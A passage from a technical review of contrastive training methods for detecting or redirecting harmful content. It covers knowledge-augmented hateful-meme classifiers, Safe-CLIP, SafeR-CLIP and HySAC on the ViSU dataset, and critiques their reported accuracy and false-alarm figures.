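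The inserted knowledge adds about three points of F1 on the Chinese memes and 19 on the Bengali ones. The Bengali gain is very large, even though some gain is plausible in a low-resource language, and a single explanation per meme accounts for nearly all of it. The explanations may convey Gemini's judgement. Li and colleagues say that this step involves no classification, yet the text inserted for an English meme about women in a kitchen describes "natural habitat" as a dehumanising metaphor, which comes close to giving the answer. On its own, Gemini labels 85.4% of the Bengali memes correctly, so Qwen could do well by learning to follow Gemini.

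Li and colleagues also suggest that such explanations help with transfer between languages, but they trained their Bengali model on Bengali memes, so the result doesn't test transfer. For label-based contrastive training outside English, the nearest evidence is still Khanal's small experiment on Nepali memes, which used Qwen3-VL instead of CLIP and found a gain that could easily be due to chance.

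### Pulling unsafe content towards safe content

Image generators and search engines also use CLIP, and an unsafe query can make them return unsafe pictures. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) retrained CLIP to ignore whatever makes an input unsafe. Its definition of unsafe content covers 20 categories, including hate, harassment, violence, nudity, suicide, theft and weapons.

Training needs matched safe and unsafe examples, so the researchers generated them from ordinary photos and captions. The language model Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 example pairs, rewrote each caption as an unsafe one, and an image generator made an image from the new caption. The dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 sets, each containing a safe photo $v$, its caption $t$, an unsafe caption $t^*$ and an unsafe image $v^*$.

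The main loss has the same form as CLIP's. For unsafe captions it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(T(t_i^*),V_0(v_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\text{sim}(T(t_i^*),V_0(v_j))/\tau}}$$

where *T* is the text encoder in training and $V_0$ is the original image encoder, which stays frozen. The anchor is the unsafe caption, its positive is the matching safe photo, and the negatives are the other safe photos in the batch. A similar term pulls unsafe images towards safe captions. Further terms pull each unsafe input towards the safe one of its own kind and hold safe inputs near their original positions.

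This is the reverse of hate-aware training. RGCL treats the sprinter meme as a hard negative for the snail meme and pushes the two apart, whereas Safe-CLIP would treat such a harmless counterpart as the positive. If Safe-CLIP succeeded perfectly, both memes would have the same embedding. That would be useful in an image generator, but no classifier in a moderation system could then tell the memes apart.

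Safe-CLIP is far from that point. Given an unsafe caption as the query, it ranked the matching safe image first in 8.0% of cases, compared with 2.0% for CLIP. It still ranked the matching unsafe image first in 47.7%, so its embeddings must retain much of the difference. It did better with real photos. In a search over nude images and 10,000 random ones, the share of unsafe captions that returned a nude image fell from 57.1% with CLIP to 8.4% with Safe-CLIP.

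The retraining also damaged CLIP's general abilities. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) measured zero-shot accuracy on 11 image datasets. CLIP averaged 74.3% and Safe-CLIP 52.2%. Fine-tuning on ViSU's safe pairs alone gave 67.3%, so about 15 of the 22 lost points come from redirecting unsafe content.

Yousaf and colleagues blame the choice of pairs. In one ViSU set, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and its safe counterpart describes a cake next to some fruit. A caption about a child at a table with food would be a better match, but Safe-CLIP's loss treats it as a negative if it is in the same batch. SafeR-CLIP instead searches the dataset for the safe caption $\hat{t}$ closest to the unsafe one. Its only negative is the unsafe caption itself, as the original text encoder $T_0$ embeds it. For an unsafe image and the image encoder in training,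 *V*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+e^{\text{sim}(V(v^*),T_0(t^*))-\text{sim}(V(v^*),T_0(\hat{t}))}\Big)$$

This loss has the same form as the contrastive loss in RA-HMD, with one retrieved positive, one negative and no temperature. But RA-HMD searches for the nearest example with the opposite label to push the anchor away from it, while SafeR-CLIP pulls the anchor towards it.

The change raised average accuracy to 60.2%, which is still 14 points below the original CLIP. It also improved redirection. On 1,000 new sets with more closely matched captions, unsafe captions led to the right safe image in 79.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP. Both systems are contrastive methods on CLIP, and their results show that matched pairs can move harmful content a long way in its embedding space, but don't show that this helps detect hate.

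### Keeping unsafe content at a distance

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ViSU data but keeps safe and unsafe content apart. Its model, HySAC, places CLIP's embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space where room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. Safe captions should lie closest to the centre, followed by safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images. Distance from the centre then indicates safety, which leaves direction free to represent the topic.

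HySAC's contrastive losses don't create this order. They even treat an unsafe caption and the matching safe photo as a positive pair. The separation comes from an additional loss, in which each safe image defines a cone that opens away from the centre and the matching unsafe caption has to lie inside it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max(0,\;\phi-\eta\,\omega),\qquad \omega=\arcsin\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

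Here φ is the angle between the cone's axis and the line from the safe image to the unsafe caption, ω is half the width of the cone, and η adjusts how strict the loss is. The parameter κ sets the curvature, and ‖*q*‖ grows with the safe image's distance from the centre. At κ = 1, ω is 24 degrees when ‖*q*‖ is 0.5 and 12 degrees when ‖*q*‖ is 1.

To find a safe replacement, HySAC moves the query towards the centre before searching. It then ranks the matching safe image first for 30.5% of unsafe captions. This falls to 1.4% without the cone loss between safe images and unsafe captions. When HySAC moves the query to the unsafe region instead, it finds the matching unsafe image in 81.1% of cases, compared with 68.4% for CLIP. Unlike Safe-CLIP, HySAC makes unsafe content easier to recognise, so its aim is much closer to that of hate-aware training.

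A threshold on the distance from the centre turns HySAC into a classifier. Poppi and colleagues tested it on nude images and on a mixed set with nudity, violence and firearms as well as safe pictures:

| Threshold | Nude images caught | Mixed unsafe images caught | Safe images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 100% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 0.52 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 43.7% |
| 0.53 | 89.2% | 93.2% | 16.5% |
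| 0.54 | 59.6% | 76.9% | 3.6% |

In the paper's main comparison with other classifiers, HySAC scores 99.5% on nudity and has a false alarm rate of 16.5% on the mixed set, but no single threshold in the table achieves both. The nudity test contains no safe images, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. HySAC's reported accuracy on the mixed set is 78.9%, but its error rates imply about 88%.

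Another problem is that ViSU's safe images are photographs and its unsafe ones all come from an image generator, so distance from the centre may partly reflect whether a picture is machine-made. The results on the test with real unsafe images make it unlikely that distance reflects only this. But the safe pictures in that test contain no people, so it can't show how often HySAC would flag a harmless photo of someone. Neither test covers hateful memes.

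### A single direction for harm

A linear head scores every input along one direction of the embedding. A direction for hate already has to cover attacks on different groups and exclude counterspeech that uses the same words. A direction for all harmful content would also have to cover nudity, blood, theft and suicide, which have little in common visually.

A single direction for all kinds of harm may detect each one only weakly. If the 20 categories in ViSU corresponded to 20 directions at right angles to one another, the direction that treats them all equally would have a similarity of only $1/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.22$ to each. If random variation were also equally large in every direction, a score along this shared direction would have 22% of the signal for any one harm that a score along that harm's own direction has, with the same amount of noise. Real categories overlap, as violence and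 blood do, so the loss would be smaller. Still, a classifier that covers one harm doesn't necessarily cover another. In tests by Poppi and colleagues, Q16, a classifier meant for a broad range of unsafe images, caught only 28.5% of nude images.

Separate directions avoid this but add false alarms. If 20 independent detectors each flagged 1% of harmless posts, together they would flag about 18%. But separate detectors would let a platform choose a different threshold for each harm. Each unsafe caption generated for ViSU has a category, so a supervised contrastive loss could use those categories as labels and give each harm its own region.

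Even a separate region for hate would not be enough for the many hateful memes whose picture and caption are harmful only together, as in the skunk meme. In ViSU, by contrast, the unsafe image illustrates the unsafe caption, so each is usually harmful by itself.
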